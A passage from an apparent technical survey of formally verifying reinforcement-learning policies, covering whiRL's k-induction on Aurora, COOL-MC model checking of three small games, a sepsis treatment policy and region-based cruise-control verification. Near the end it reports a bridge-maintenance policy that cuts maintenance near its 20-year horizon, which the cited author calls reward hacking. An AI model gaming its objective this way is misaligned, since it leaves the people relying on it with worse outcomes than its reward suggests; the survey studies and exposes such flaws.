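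This controller can never enter a loop of mistakes, because the ratio would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. A bounded search will therefore find no loop at k = 10 or k = 1,000. But the search doesn't check loops longer than k, so finding no counterexample is not a proof. It also misses endless runs that never return exactly to an earlier state, which are possible when measurements vary continuously.

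Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a technique called k-induction in a second version of the tool, whiRL 2.0. For a liveness property, the solver now looks for any k consecutive mistakes, whether or not they form a loop and wherever they begin:

step(x₁,x₂) ∧ … ∧ step(x_{k−1},x_k) ∧ ¬good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬good(x_k)

where ¬ means "not". For the simple controller, the falling ratios 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 produce four mistakes in a row. A fifth would require a ratio below 2, so the query has no solution at k = 5. That proves the property for runs of any length, because an endless series of mistakes would have to contain five in a row. It also sets a deadline: the controller slows down at least once in every five decisions.

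But finding four mistakes in a row does not refute the property, since the fifth decision may be correct. whiRL 2.0 therefore alternates between bounded search to refute the property and k-induction to prove it. If neither succeeds, it increases k by one and tries again until it runs out of time.

The method for safety properties is similar. The solver looks for sequences that begin in any state and end in a bad one, and a bounded search covers the first steps from the real starting states. Amir and colleagues used this method on Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution of the next few seconds of a video. With k = 1, they proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

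### Two proofs for Aurora, one of them in doubt

Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. The proof succeeded at k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours, while the earlier bounded search had timed out on this property at k = 9. The proof holds for any number of steps and shows that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions made under these conditions.

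They also report a proof by k-induction, found within a few seconds at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. This proof and the counterexample from Eliyahu and colleagues cannot both hold for the same network. A loop of mistakes can repeat forever, giving k mistakes in a row for every k, so k-induction could never succeed on a network that has one.

The proof most likely concerns the weaker property, that Aurora eventually *changes* its rate. Amir and colleagues write that they proved the two liveness properties that the original tool could not settle, and the bounded search had settled "eventually raises" but left "eventually changes" open. Their slides from an October 2021 talk also list these as separate properties. But the formal statement in their paper requires a positive output, which means a higher rate. They may also have used a different network,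 since they describe one hidden layer of 48 nodes, whereas Jay and colleagues used two layers of 32 and 16. Until someone resolves the conflict, it is safer to treat "eventually raises its rate" as refuted for the network that Eliyahu and colleagues tested.

### Searching for the tipping point

Another way to cover all steps at once is to find an invariant, a condition that is true in every starting state and remains true after every step. If no bad state satisfies the condition, the system can never reach one. No algorithm can find a useful invariant in every case.

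An invariant in this strict sense would not help with Aurora, because every state is a starting state and the condition would have to include the bad states. The "invariants" that Amir and colleagues report for Aurora are thresholds at which a property that fails in general begins to hold. Each threshold concerns a single decision, but it applies at every step of every run because the solver checks all histories within the stated limits.

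Binary search finds the thresholds. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, when it should not, so one search looks for a limit on the size of this cut. At each step, the solver checks whether a cut of a given size is possible, and the result halves the remaining range. Another search, for heavy loss, raises the lowest permitted sending ratio until Aurora always slows down. Each search takes a few seconds.

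Amir and colleagues then trained several more copies of Aurora to a similar average reward and found that they failed in different ways. Some failed to slow down only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, so they did slow down when losses were steady. In others, the failures depended on how high the ratios were, not on how much they varied. A proof for one copy may therefore not hold for another, even if their training rewards match.

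### The verdicts cover a policy that does not sample

whiRL takes the network's output as the action itself. Eliyahu and colleagues describe Aurora as deterministic and leave stochastic policies to future work. However, Aurora did sample during training, because Jay and colleagues used PPO. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, describe the output as the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action, with a standard deviation fixed at 0.5 in their version. They also note that networking agents usually stop sampling once deployed. The whiRL results apply to an Aurora that always uses the mean, which is also the peak of the distribution and so corresponds to the most-likely-action version.

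If Aurora sampled its actions from a normal distribution, yes-or-no answers would be as uninformative as they are for a softmax policy, because any draw could be positive or negative. Even the network that failed the test for "eventually raises its rate" would satisfy that property with probability 1, since a positive draw would eventually occur.

Suppose the mean is −0.25 at every step on an idle link. The sampling agent raises its rate in about 31% of steps, so it satisfies the liveness property. But after 100 steps, its rate has typically fallen to about 54% of the initial value.

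Here too, a limit on the probability of a wrong decision would be more useful. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Aurora lowers its rate with a probability of at least 99% whenever the mean is −1.17 or less. This condition on the mean is a linear constraint on the output, so Marabou could check it for a single decision. Checking many steps would also require combining the probabilities along each run, which whiRL does not do.

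The other two policies in the study, Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM, originally produced a probability for each available action, but Eliyahu and colleagues trained variants that choose an action deterministically. Amir and colleagues later proved that when DeepRM's queue contains identical jobs, the network always gives "schedule the second job" a higher probability than "wait", even if no computing resources are free. The variant that always takes its most likely action would therefore never wait in this situation, but a version that samples its actions still could.

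Zangooei and colleagues also criticise whiRL's properties as too narrow because they describe extreme conditions chosen by hand. Eliyahu and colleagues themselves call their limits, such as 0.01 for the latency gradient, fairly ad hoc. Zangooei and colleagues instead compared pairs of nearly identical inputs across a wide range of conditions, one decision at a time. They retrained a larger Aurora, with layers of 128 nodes and a history of three intervals, and tested whether changing inputs by at most 0.01 could move the mean action from at least 0.25 to −0.25 or below. If the agent sampled its actions, it would then have at least a 48% chance of raising its rate on one input and lowering it on the other.

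They tested three properties of this kind, which differ in the inputs that may change. With each input limited to the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved that no such reversal is possible. Over the full range, two solvers timed out after ten minutes, but the third found reversals for all three properties.

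## Three small games verified with and without the policy's randomness

Gross and Spieker computed how likely each outcome is in three small computer games. They combined the policy's action probabilities with the environment's probabilities along every possible run, which whiRL could not do for Aurora. They did this for two versions of each trained network, one that samples its actions and one that always takes the most likely action. The results for the two versions agree in two of the games. In the third, the probability of a collision is 0 for one version and 1 for the other.

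The comparison builds on COOL-MC, a tool by Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. COOL-MC accepts a stochastic policy but checks only its most probable action in each state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* still describes COOL-MC as querying the policy for one action per state, so its results may not cover an agent that samples its actions.

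### The games and the networks

In Freeway, the agent is a chicken that can move up, move down or wait while crossing a busy road. It earns one point for reaching the other side, and the game ends when it gets there or a car hits it. In Crazy Climber, the agent climbs a wall, earns a point per level, and can move sideways or wait to dodge falling objects. In Avoidance, the agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. It earns 100 points for every step without a collision, and a collision ends the game.

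Freeway and Crazy Climber are cut-down versions of Atari games. Freeway, for instance, keeps the chicken in the middle column and uses far fewer pixels than the original.

Gross and Spieker trained one network per game with PPO. The largest, for Crazy Climber, has two layers and 1,024 neurons. They run the network on each state of the game and read off the probabilities, so the number of states limits their method, and network size matters much less than it did for ACAS Xu.

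### Building the chain

The construction has three steps:

1. Begin in the start state and run the network. Keep every action whose probability is above zero, look up in the game's model where each one can lead, and do the same for every new state until no more turn up.
2. Compute the transition probabilities with the induced-chain formula from the first section. In the four-position example given there, both UP and DOWN can lead from A to C, so the chance of that step is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.
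3. Give the resulting Markov chain to Storm, together with the property.

For the most-likely-action version, step 1 keeps only the top-ranked action in each state. The builder can also skip states that don't affect the property, so the chains for two properties of the same game can differ in size.

### Writing the properties in PCTL

Storm needs the property in a formal language. Gross and Spieker use PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, which combines a statement about a run with a limit on its probability. For example,

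P<0.1 [ F collision ]

means that the probability of eventually reaching a collision is below 10%. The F stands for "eventually" and sets no time limit. Writing F<=100 instead restricts the statement to the first 100 steps. Strict PCTL only allows yes-or-no statements of this kind, but Storm also accepts P=? in place of the threshold and then returns the probability itself.

The other operator in the experiment is U, for "until". A run satisfies "a U b" if b becomes true at some point and a is true at every step before that. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* has an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent slides around a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. Squares 0 to 3 form the top row, and square 7 is a hole. The query P=? [ pos<=3 U pos=7 ] gives the probability that the agent stays in the top row until it falls into that hole. This probability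 was 0.061 for a conventionally trained policy. An "eventually" query would also have counted falls into the same hole from other rows.

### Where the two versions agree and where they do not

Gross and Spieker ran four queries and also checked each game's complete model without any policy. The last column, which reports these checks, must contain the highest probability any policy could achieve, since the trained policies sometimes score lower.

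| Query | Most-likely-action version | Stochastic policy | Highest for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: eventually reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: turns back after entering the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: eventually collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

In the first Freeway result, the average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.78, or 78 successful crossings, but an exact calculation puts the finished policy's probability of crossing safely at 0.7. Sampling error over 100 episodes could easily explain the gap, and the network was still changing while the episodes ran. The last column shows that some policy crosses safely every time, so the 30% failure rate is due to the network, not the traffic. Volk and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for their orchard game. The policy with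 the best chance of winning picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy optimized for picking cherries.

However, a policy can produce the same result with and without randomness while behaving differently. *MC PIA*, a documentation page for COOL-MC, sets up Avoidance on a 5×5 grid. The agent and the two obstacles each have two coordinates, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, the size of the complete model. When the policy always takes its most likely action, the chain has only 625 states, or 5^4, which is the number of ways to place two obstacles while the agent stays put. So the agent apparently never leaves its first cell, perhaps because it keeps pushing against the edge of the grid. When the policy samples its actions, the agent can reach all 25 cells, yet the collision probability is 0.84 in both cases.

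### From 0 to 1 in Crazy Climber

The Crazy Climber result shows very little about how often the sampled policy makes a mistake, because the query has no time limit. In the 0.99 example from the first section, failure was certain over unlimited steps, and it would still be certain if the fatal action had a probability of one in a billion.

What matters is whether the risk keeps coming back. If p_t is the chance of failing at step t, given survival until then, the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product

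(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…

This product can stay above zero if the risk shrinks fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it equals one half. But a memoryless policy in a finite game takes the same risk every time it returns to a state, so it can avoid eventual failure only if the game ends or it reaches a part of the game where failure is impossible.

This also explains why the other two games show no such jump. A Freeway run ends when the chicken crosses or a car hits it, which leaves limited room for slips. The Avoidance query stops at 100 steps. Without that limit, both versions would very probably have scored 1.0 there as well. (A constant risk of about 1.8% per step is enough to produce 0.84 over 100 steps.)

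Another reason not to judge the training by the reported 1.0 is that, if the figure is exact, an untrained network would also score 1.0 in Crazy Climber, and so would a network trained a hundred times longer. In a finite Markov chain, whether the probability of eventually reaching a failure is 0, 1 or in between depends only on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are, and every softmax policy makes the same steps possible.

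The training record suggests the sampled policy is fairly good. PPO samples its actions during training, and the policy climbed an average of 76 levels per episode over 100 episodes. If it can climb at most one level per step, its episodes lasted at least 76 steps on average.

A query with a time limit would have settled the matter. Gross and Spieker could have added the collision probabilities for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps with little extra computing time, because nearly all of the time went into building the chain rather than checking it. In the 2022 study, Gross and colleagues used a 15-step query for Crazy Climber and got 0, but on a different network that always took its top-ranked action.

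The other option is the expected time to failure, which Storm computes for queries that begin with T=? instead of P=?. The expected time is 0 in a failure state. In any other state s it satisfies

T(s) = 1 + Σ_s′ P(s,s′) T(s′)

because the agent takes one step and then continues from wherever it lands. In the 0.99 example, this becomes T = 1 + 0.99T, so T = 100. With a fatal action of probability one in a billion, T would be a billion steps. Both policies score 1.0 on the unbounded query, but for most purposes the second one is safe.

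Gross and colleagues used this query on a 10×10 version of Avoidance and found that one trained policy takes 471 steps on average to collide. *MC PIA* lists 291 steps for a policy trained for only two episodes. Such averages can mislead because early failures are common. In the 0.99 example, half the runs fail within 69 steps, although the mean is 100. The expected time is also infinite whenever there is any chance of never failing, so it would not be useful in Freeway.

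### The sampled policy reaches every state

The main advantage claimed for COOL-MC was that a chain restricted to one policy can be much smaller than the complete model. Gross and colleagues cut the number of states from 8,576 to 252 in a taxi game and from 14,760 to 130 in a simple stock market. In the 10×10 version of Avoidance, the number of states fell only from 1,077,628 to 1,000,000, but the number of transitions fell by three quarters. That was enough for Storm to handle the chain, though it had run out of memory on the complete model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) likewise attributes the reduction to a single deterministic policy reaching only some of the states.

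With sampling, the saving in states disappears:

| Query | States: most-likely-action version | States: stochastic policy | States: complete model | Time: most-likely-action version | Time: stochastic policy | Time: complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, other side | 123 | 496 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s | 0.06 s |
| Freeway, turning back | 21 | 272 | 272 | 0.5 s | 6 s | 0.07 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s | 0.4 s |
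| Avoidance | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s | 2.0 s |

The stochastic chain has as many states as the complete model in all four rows, as expected from a softmax, which never gives an action zero probability. Gross and Spieker write that the complete model has more states and transitions than either chain, but their figures support this only for transitions. The stochastic chain has fewer transitions (270,336 against 385,024 in Crazy Climber) because step 2 merges different actions that lead to the same next state.

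The study of quantum policies confirms the explanation. In each of three games, it compares two differently trained policies and finds that their chains are the same size, which it attributes to both policies giving every action some probability. The complete model of Frozen Lake has 17 states. The sampled policies reached all 17, while a deterministic policy in another study reached 14.

So for a sampled policy, exploring only the reachable states takes longer and doesn't reduce the number of states. The complete Crazy Climber model took 0.4 seconds to build and check, while the chain for the stochastic policy took nearly 22 minutes. *MC PIA* attributes the slowness to building the chain state by state. It would probably be quicker to build the complete model in Storm first, run the network on all 40,960 states in a few large batches, and then weight the transitions. Storm can already apply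 a policy to a finished model, as Volk and colleagues demonstrate with policies that Storm itself computed.

The state counts also affect how to interpret a result of zero. The most-likely-action version of Crazy Climber gets 0.0 because the policy learned in training to avoid every state where an object could hit it, while other policies do collide. If a sampled softmax policy got 0.0, every other policy for that game would get 0.0 too.

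### Cutting off unlikely actions

One remedy removes unlikely actions by setting every action probability below a chosen threshold to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.03, the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.918, 0.082 and 0. The chain can then shrink, and a result of zero again depends on what the network has learned.

Game-playing programs already do this to play better. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained to play Stratego, a board game in which the players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Its softmax gave small probabilities to obvious blunders. A game can last 2,000 moves, so some of those blunders would eventually happen, and an opponent who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until one did.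 Perolat and colleagues therefore dropped all actions with probabilities below 0.03 during play and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/16. They did not make DeepNash always play the most likely action, because an opponent can exploit a player who is too predictable. The program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), which plays a variant of chess with hidden pieces, chooses randomly among at most three moves and adds the probability of the excluded moves to its top choice.

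Whether a cut-off makes an agent safer depends on which actions it removes. In the 0.99 example, a threshold of 0.03 removes the fatal action and lowers the failure probability from 63% to zero. If the fatal action had a probability of 0.04, the threshold would keep it, and the agent would still fail within 100 steps 98% of the time. A cut-off can also remove a useful action. If a chicken waits at the kerb with probability 0.98 and steps out with probability 0.02, the sampled policy sets off after 50 steps on average, but with the cut-off it waits forever.

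The cut-off policy is a different policy from the original, so a team that verifies it must also deploy it. If the deployed network still samples from its full softmax, the proof covers it only in part. Suppose the cut removes a total probability of at most δ in any state. The original policy behaves exactly like the cut-off policy until it draws a removed action. The chance that it draws one within k steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, so the two policies' probabilities of failing within k steps differ by at most that amount.

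With four actions and a threshold of one in a million, δ is at most three in a million, and over 100 steps the difference is at most 0.03 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.03, δ could be as high as 0.09, and the bound over 100 steps is close to 100%, which is useless. If the number of steps is unlimited, the bound is useless for any threshold.

A single check can cover both the cut-off policy and the most-likely-action version. After step 1 of the construction, the model contains the permitted actions but not yet their probabilities. Storm can compute the highest failure probability over all ways of choosing among those actions. If that is low enough, the failure probability is acceptable whether the agent samples from the permitted actions or always takes the most likely one. Gross and colleagues used such "permissive" policies for a different problem, a taxi with an imprecise fuel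 gauge. They allowed every action that the network would take at any fuel level consistent with the reading, and computed the best and worst cases.

Another option is to leave the policy alone and ignore unlikely states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, look for a "core", a set of states that the system leaves with probability below some small ε. In their aircraft example, the core leaves out what happens after a cosmic ray flips a critical bit in the flight computer, an event with a probability of one in ten billion. The analysis assumes that such a flip always causes a crash, and its answer is still correct to within ε.

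For a game like Crazy Climber, this approach also needs a time limit, because if the slips keep recurring, the agent eventually leaves any core that excludes their consequences. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that if every state can be reached from every other, ignoring even one state rules out any guarantee over an infinite run. They therefore also define a core for n steps, which gives a rigorous bound on what happens within those steps.

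### What the method requires

The method works only for discrete states and actions, so it cannot handle Aurora unless Aurora's continuous measurements and sending rates are first divided into finitely many pieces. It also requires a memoryless policy, which rules out DeepNash, the best-known system that uses a cut-off, because its input includes the last 40 moves. Stratego is also too large, with a game tree of about 10^535 nodes. COOL-MC failed on a much smaller problem, a 12×12 version of Avoidance with about three million states, though it was running on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

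Verification also requires someone to write down the game's exact probabilities. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one environment and verify it in a separately written model, but it does not check that the two match. A mismatch is a much bigger concern for a robot than for a simplified Atari game.

Gross and Spieker trained one network per game, all with seed 128. The copies of Aurora in the previous case had similar rewards but failed in different ways. Similarly, another seed might produce a Crazy Climber network that ranks a fatal move first in some reachable state. The result for its most-likely-action version would then no longer be 0.0, but the result for the sampled policy would still be 1.0.

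## A sepsis treatment policy compared with the limits of its model

The designers of the three small games specified the exact probabilities, but for a medical treatment they must be estimated from patient records. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (February 2026), Dennis Gross used a model estimated this way. He first computed the best and worst results that any treatment policy could achieve in the model, then compared a trained policy with those limits.

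Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors adjust the doses of both as the patient's condition changes.

### A model counted from patient records

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the model from the records of about 17,000 patients. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database that covers the years 2001 to 2012 at a single Boston teaching hospital, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022). The construction has four steps:

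1. Divide each hospital stay into four-hour blocks, and describe the patient in each block by 47 numbers, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses.
2. Group similar blocks into patient conditions, which become the states. The final model has 713 of them, plus three states for survival, death and the end of a run. Gross added a start state that admits patients in the same proportions as the records, which makes 717.
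3. Combine five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors, which gives 25 actions.
4. Estimate each transition probability by counting: of all the times that doctors took action a in state s, what share led to state s′?

In many states, doctors rarely or never used some of the 25 combinations. If a combination was used 20 times or fewer in a state, the model assigns it the average effect of the more common ones there, so a policy that recommends an unusual dose gets the results of an ordinary one. This is defensible for a benchmark, because the alternative is to invent outcomes, but it means the model cannot show the harm done by treatments that doctors avoided. In the model, 78% of patients survive under a policy that picks doses at random, the same share as under the doctors' estimated policy.

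### What no policy can change

Let V(s) be the highest probability of survival that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in the survival state and 0 in the death state. Everywhere else it satisfies

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Taking the minimum over actions instead gives the lowest probability. With Storm, Gross computed these limits, among others:

| Outcome in the model | Lowest for any policy | Highest for any policy |
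|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ dysfunction at some point | 0.4428 | not reported |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | not reported |
| Death without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.0504 | not reported |

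"Severe organ dysfunction" means a state in the top quartile for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. "High lactate" and "low blood pressure" are also defined by quartile, so none of the three labels is based on a clinical threshold.

The choice of treatment can change survival by 24 percentage points, but about 12.5% of patients die under every policy. The figure of 0.4428 is easier to misread because it includes patients who arrive with severe organ dysfunction, which no treatment could have prevented.

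A single policy also cannot reach all the limits at once. A policy that held severe organ dysfunction to 0.4428 would leave 0.5572 of patients without it. At most 0.4667 can survive without severe organ dysfunction, so at least 0.0905 would die without it, well above the minimum of 0.0504. A policy that reached 0.0504 would have to let at least 0.4829 of patients develop severe organ dysfunction. Gross calls this second policy "the most favorable", but it reaches 0.0504 partly by making patients develop severe organ dysfunction before they die.

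### A policy trained on the answers

Gross's network takes the 47 numbers as input and has four layers of 512 neurons. He trained it in two phases.

The first was behavioural cloning, or training by imitation. Storm produces both the figure of 0.8751 and a policy that achieves it, and the network learned to reproduce that policy's action in each state.

The second phase was 25,000 episodes of PPO with a shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that isn't permitted. Shields usually block dangerous actions and let the agent choose among the rest. This one permitted only the actions Storm had found to be optimal and replaced any other action with a randomly chosen optimal one.

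The trained policy's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the optimum. This is unsurprising, because the network has roughly 800,000 weights and had to reproduce about 700 decisions, all of which Storm had supplied. The second phase of training used only optimal treatments. If the algorithm credited the outcome of a replacement treatment to the network's own choice, a poor choice would have looked as good as an optimal one.

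The check does confirm that the copying worked, since the shield was active only in training. PPO without such help averaged 0.86 over 1,000 training runs by Choudhary and colleagues. Their runs used a table instead of a network, and the figure is for a policy that was still sampling its actions.

The recipe requires solving the complete model, so it can't be used on models too large for Storm. Gross gives another reason to train a network even when Storm can solve the problem. Storm's policy lists an action for each state number, while a network that reads measurements might also handle patients who fit none of the states. The survival figure isn't evidence for this, because it comes from the same states the network was trained on.

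The induced chain has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full model, but it still contains all 717 states. Patients' conditions develop so unpredictably that even a deterministic policy reaches every state.

In the chain, about 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 54% receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point. The policy chooses the maximum dose of both in only 2.8% of states, but about 10% of patients pass through one of those states, so counting states understates how common this treatment is.

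### Removing one input at a time

The survival probability does not show which measurements the policy uses. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduced a test for this. The test sets all the network's connections from one input to zero, rebuilds the induced chain and recomputes the property with Storm. In the Avoidance game, removing one position coordinate cut the probability of 100 steps without a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi game, removing one coordinate of the passenger's location did not change the probability of completing two jobs.

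Survival under the sepsis policy fell most when Gross removed the network's input for the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In a second test, he left the network intact, shuffled the values of one input at a time across states, and measured how much the chosen actions changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

Gross suspects that the policy learned a simple rule, such as continuing or adjusting the last dose, instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could work in the model, where past doses and conditions are correlated, and fail in a hospital where they are not. The survival figure does not reveal this problem.

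However, Gross's summary that the policy relies "almost entirely" on past doses goes further than the tests support. An input can rank first even when the others still matter a lot. A rule based on the last dose alone would probably not match the optimum across more than 700 states. Setting an input to zero can also produce a combination of values that no real patient has, which may account for part of the drop in survival.

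Evidence from the same database suggests the concern is justified. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compared a policy that receives past doses with one that does not. The policy with past doses imitated doctors far more closely, with an error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Ren and Liao then raised only the lactate values in the test data. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. The policy without past doses increased treatment by about 10%, but the policy with them cut it by about 15%, then partly reversed the cut at extreme lactate values.

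Ren and Liao's explanation is that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records do not label these cases. A policy that imitates the records may learn to reduce treatment for the sickest patients. Ren and Liao also trained the two policies differently, so past doses may not be the only cause.

Model checking can look for such behaviour directly. One question that Gross suggests is how often the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. In PCTL this could be

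P=? [ F (low_pressure & no_vasopressor) ]

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for an earlier sepsis policy, the AI Clinician. Further properties could be based on such hazards, though some of these would need a larger model. For example, Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Checking for these changes would require the model's state to include the last action.

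### What the guarantee covers

The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates. Choudhary and colleagues built a second version that differed only in how many times an action must have been used before the model uses its counts. Lowering this threshold from 20 to 5 raised the best possible survival from 0.88 to 0.96. In the actual records, 77% of patients survived.

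They suspect that policies in the second version exploit rare actions that happened to turn out well. As a simplified example, suppose a treatment leads directly to survival with probability 0.77. If doctors used it 6 times, there is a 21% chance that every patient survived and the treatment looks perfect. With 21 uses, the chance is 0.4%. Optimizing the policy favors these lucky cases, so the "highest for any policy" tends to be too high when data are scarce.

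A more cautious method replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval and computes the result for the worst values within the intervals. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard version. To give 95% confidence in the whole model, this version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all combinations of state, action and next state, of which ICU-Sepsis has about 12.8 million. The intervals become so wide that an outcome that never occurred in 21 uses of an action could still have a probability of up to about 0.6. Gross did not use intervals, and a survival guarantee based on them would probably be far below 0.8751.

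Intervals also cannot correct a bias in the records. Suppose doctors give vasopressors mainly to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest. More of these patients die, so the model overestimates the drug's risk. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that modelling treatment as an MDP does not remove this confounding. Zhao also points out that doctors may change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients' treatment would result from a mixture of human and machine decisions. The verification assumes that doctors follow every recommendation.

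Treatment has also changed since 2012. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) provides prepared records of 35,239 patients from the successor database, MIMIC-IV, which could be used to build a newer model. Gross says that ICU-Sepsis should not guide medical practice, as do Choudhary and colleagues.

Finally, PPO trains a stochastic policy, but the survival probability of 0.8751 is for the version that always takes the most likely action. Sampling actions instead cannot raise this probability, and lowers it if the network gives any probability to worse actions in states that patients reach.

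The loss is limited, though, because no policy can lower survival below 0.633. We can give a better bound if we know the total probability of suboptimal actions in each state. Suppose it is never more than 1%. Runs under an optimal policy last about 11 steps on average, so at most about 11% of patients would receive a suboptimal action, and survival would be at least 0.76. The method that Gross and Spieker used for the three games could compute the exact figure, since a model with 717 states is small enough for it.

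### A bridge policy that misses its bound

The same kind of comparison is more informative when the policy has not copied the optimum. In *Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance* (March 2026), Gross trained a PPO policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget that renews every four years. The reward favours keeping the bridges standing at low cost, and Gross used no cloning or shield.

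The probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years is 0.0355 under this policy, although the lowest possible value is 0. The policy exhausts its budget with a probability of only about one in a million, so a lack of money does not explain the difference. The induced chain has 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model, so following a single policy saves a lot of work in this case.

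Gross also found that the policy responds unevenly to the bridges' conditions. When bridge 2 is in the worst condition, the policy's output is still more sensitive to the condition of bridge 1. When bridge 3 is the worst, its condition ranks only sixth among the seven inputs in influence on the output.

In another test, Gross altered the date given to the policy so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years. The failure probability rose to 0.075, probably because the policy does less maintenance towards the end. Maintenance lowers its reward, and a collapse after year 20 has no effect on it. Gross calls this reward hacking, although a 20-year objective also encourages this behaviour.

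Most of the deterioration rates in the model are invented, so the failure probabilities are not estimates for real bridges. The network neglects bridge 3 and reduces maintenance near the end, and these patterns could reappear in a more realistic model.

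## Bounding action probabilities in cruise control and pendulum tasks

Storm can list every state in the sepsis model because there are only 717. No program can do this for the distance between two cars, which can take any value within a range.

When the agent starts from a single known state, a program can follow every possible run. With two actions, there are at most 2^7 = 128 runs of 7 steps. Bacci and Parker explain in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the difficulty comes from requiring the agent to be safe from a whole range of start states, each with its own set of runs. Rounding the values to a grid doesn't help much. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Bacci tried listing every state to three decimal places and stopped at six steps because longer horizons took more than five hours.

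Verifiers therefore group infinitely many states into a region and compute where the whole region can go next.

### Following a region under a deterministic policy

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, applied this idea to a simple form of cruise control. Two cars drive in a straight line. The lead car keeps a constant speed of 28 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent in the car behind chooses to accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The network scores both actions, and the agent takes the one with the higher score. Given a region of possible states, the method finds the next region in three steps:

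1. Pick an action, and keep the part of the region where the network gives that action the highest score.
2. Apply the equations of motion for that action to every state in this part.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape, because the exact set becomes more complicated with every step.

The method repeats this for the other action, and the shapes together form the next region. Each shape is a template polyhedron, a flat-sided body whose faces point in directions chosen in advance. For each direction, the method solves an optimization program to find how far the set extends and places a face there.

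If a region includes a crash state, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include states that no real run reaches. If no region does, and a new region eventually falls entirely inside the earlier ones, no further states can appear, so the regions together form an invariant and the policy is safe for unlimited time.

The choice of directions largely determines whether this works. Suppose the rear car is between 0 and 10 metres along the road and the lead car is exactly 20 metres ahead of it, so between 20 and 30. A rectangle has a separate range for each car, so it also contains the case in which the rear car is at 10 metres and the lead car at 20. The smallest gap in the rectangle is therefore 10 metres, although the true gap is always 20. Manganaris and colleagues report that early methods for such systems often had large over-approximation errors.

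An octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of quantities, so it preserves the 20-metre gap. But it still bounds each car's position, which keeps increasing, so no new region falls inside the earlier ones. The template that worked for cruise control leaves out the positions and bounds the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the rear car's acceleration.

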